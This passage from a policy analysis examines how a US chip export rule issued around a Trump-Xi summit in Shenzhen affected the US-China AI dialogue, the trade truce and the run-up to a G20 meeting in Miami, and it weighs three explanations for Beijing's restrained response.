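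The readout records one agreement between the two sides, to map out an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", so its drafters distinguished agreements from Xi's own appeals, and they put AI among the appeals. Perhaps Bessent presented a remark that both presidents made as a firmer agreement than it was. Or China may have accepted the idea but preferred not to publish a commitment about its armed forces. The understanding rests on an American account of a private conversation until Beijing confirms it or the two governments publish a text.

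Chips are also missing from the readout, although the new rule took effect that day. On trade, Xi asked only that the two sides communicate more and "address each other's concerns". The one explicit warning in the readout is about Taiwan, where he urged the United States to avoid "major disruptions" to relations. That fits earlier history, when disputes over Taiwan interrupted talks with China but technology controls did not.

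China's commerce and foreign ministries had attacked the rule two days earlier. The Commerce Ministry called it an abuse of export controls and threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times). The Foreign Ministry also accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", China's term for applying American law abroad (Xinhua).

Both ministries said the rule went against what the two sides had already agreed, and MOFCOM specifically cited the consensus between the two presidents. With that wording, Beijing blames the administration for departing from an understanding Trump himself had reached, which lets him correct the problem without Beijing having to attack him. The wording also fits the view in Beijing, which Garcia Herrero described, that recent restrictions come from divisions in Washington.

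Xi then welcomed Trump warmly, meeting him at the airport, which according to Ng he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. China had reasons unrelated to AI to keep the meeting friendly, since it was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and wanted to look like a steady partner.

Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue in its response to the rule. In September MOFCOM had answered the accusations about distillation by pointing to the planned dialogue as a place for constructive discussion. In November it asked only for a return to "consultation and cooperation", without threatening the AI channel or trying to move the chip dispute into it.

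### How much the officials overlap

Bessent worked on both agendas, though they were separate. He leads the trade rounds and the AI talks, and he was also involved in the chip rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

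China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, takes part in both channels. Xinhua reported the AI discussion in New York as part of the consultations on economic and trade issues, so for China the AI channel under Trump began within the trade talks.

When different departments handled the two subjects, a government could excuse a badly timed chip rule as the work of officials who knew little about the AI talks. Beijing can't easily believe that about this rule, because the same officials handle both subjects. If they could have linked the two and didn't, that is slightly better evidence that they chose to keep them separate than if unconnected departments had failed to link them. But the separation then depends on the judgement of a few officials, who could abandon it at their next meeting.

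American officials kept chips off the agenda of the AI talks, but good relations with China may still have affected how strictly they enforced the controls. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to one company. Trump acknowledged the tension between Treasury and Commerce, said he understood "both sides of it", and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. If Trump was right, Lutnick weighed a chip restriction against the wider relationship without China asking him to. The department's long pause in blacklisting Chinese companies looks like another example.

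Domestic politics explains the rule's timing better than a desire for leverage in Shenzhen does. Morrison Foerster connects the rule to worldwide attention to chip diversion and to predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress, and the Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. No public account of the summit suggests that Trump offered to soften the rule in return for anything on AI.

### The November round and the meeting in Miami

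The September texts had promised another AI exchange by the end of November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes still listed the talks as due.

There is no public sign that officials held a separate round before the end of the month. Neither side has described the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, though it might count, since neither September text specifies who must take part. The conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to compare test methods.

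Trade talks made more progress. The Board of Trade, which grew out of the May summit to identify goods for lower tariffs, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon. So officials from both countries were able to meet that month. Chinese displeasure over the remote-access rule might explain the missing AI round, but the AI talks after the Beijing summit had also run late, and nobody has given a reason this time.

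Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The publicly known part of their agenda is about trade. They have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods and decide what happens to the truce after 10 January. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, treats its future as undecided.

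Chips will be harder to avoid in Shenzhen than at the earlier summits. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, quotes Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thinks the main question is what it would take to extend the truce. He says the focus of the dispute has moved from tariffs to export controls on both sides, and that the governments might negotiate up to the deadline. The presidents can hardly discuss an extension without discussing some of those controls. Around the time of the meeting, Congress may also be about to pass the defence bill, whose new limits on chips and chipmaking machines would give China another grievance.

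If the AI round has slipped to December, Bessent and He could be discussing incident warnings and the truce in the same few days. They managed to discuss both in New York, but they had no deadline a few weeks away then. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip rule, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test relations.

### Three explanations for November

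The simplest explanation is that the two agendas can be pursued separately. The United States imposed a severe chip rule, and the AI channel still produced a modest new understanding three days later. Bessent openly defended keeping them separate, saying that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The record on the American side supports him, because Washington wanted progress on AI but didn't hold back the rule to get it.

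The evidence from the Chinese side is weaker. Xi spoke about AI risks without raising chips, and his ministries attacked the rule without threatening the AI talks, which is consistent with a decision to keep the subjects separate. But China confirmed neither the guardrails nor the military understanding, and the promised round of talks seems not to have taken place. A government that wanted to slow the AI talks without being blamed could have acted the same way.

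A less flattering explanation is that the AI commitments contain too little to be worth withholding. A threat to refuse cooperation works only if the other side would give something up to avoid the refusal. If Xi had declined to say that humans should control AI, American companies and soldiers would have lost nothing, and he would have looked reckless while hosting an international summit. He had even less to withhold on guardrails, because they were undefined.

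This explains the contents of the Shenzhen understandings well, but it can't fully explain why Beijing kept the AI talks going. China suspended climate talks in 2022, partly because it had little to lose by doing so. A dialogue with few practical results is easy to cancel, and cancelling it can still hurt a government that has promoted it as a success. Bessent had publicly praised the AI talks since May, so Beijing could have embarrassed him by calling them off. The timing of the summit and Xi's relationship with Trump help explain why it didn't.

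The remaining explanation is that Beijing no longer needs American chips enough to retaliate. Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. But orders are low mainly because Beijing limits imports, not because Chinese companies don't want the chips.

The remote-access rule also affects the chips that Chinese companies use abroad, which can be stronger than the H200 and don't add to the imports Beijing wants to limit. If Chinese factories are as far behind as Bessent believes, losing access to those chips would hurt China. Some Chinese planners may welcome a rule that pushes companies towards Huawei, but the language from both ministries suggested that the government was concerned.

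The lack of immediate retaliation also doesn't show that China is indifferent. Its strongest leverage is its control of rare earths. If MOFCOM lets the pause on the October 2025 controls lapse in January, the controls can return without a new announcement aimed at the United States. It would make sense for Beijing to wait for the outcome in Miami before choosing a countermeasure, and to choose one in trade, where it can do far more damage than by cancelling AI talks.

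Weak AI commitments and Beijing's reasons to wait explain the events of November better than indifference to chips does. Deliberate separation of the two agendas probably also played a part, especially in Washington. A harder test would come after 17 February if data centres start turning away Chinese customers. By then the two governments might also have a working incident line, which would give both something useful to lose.
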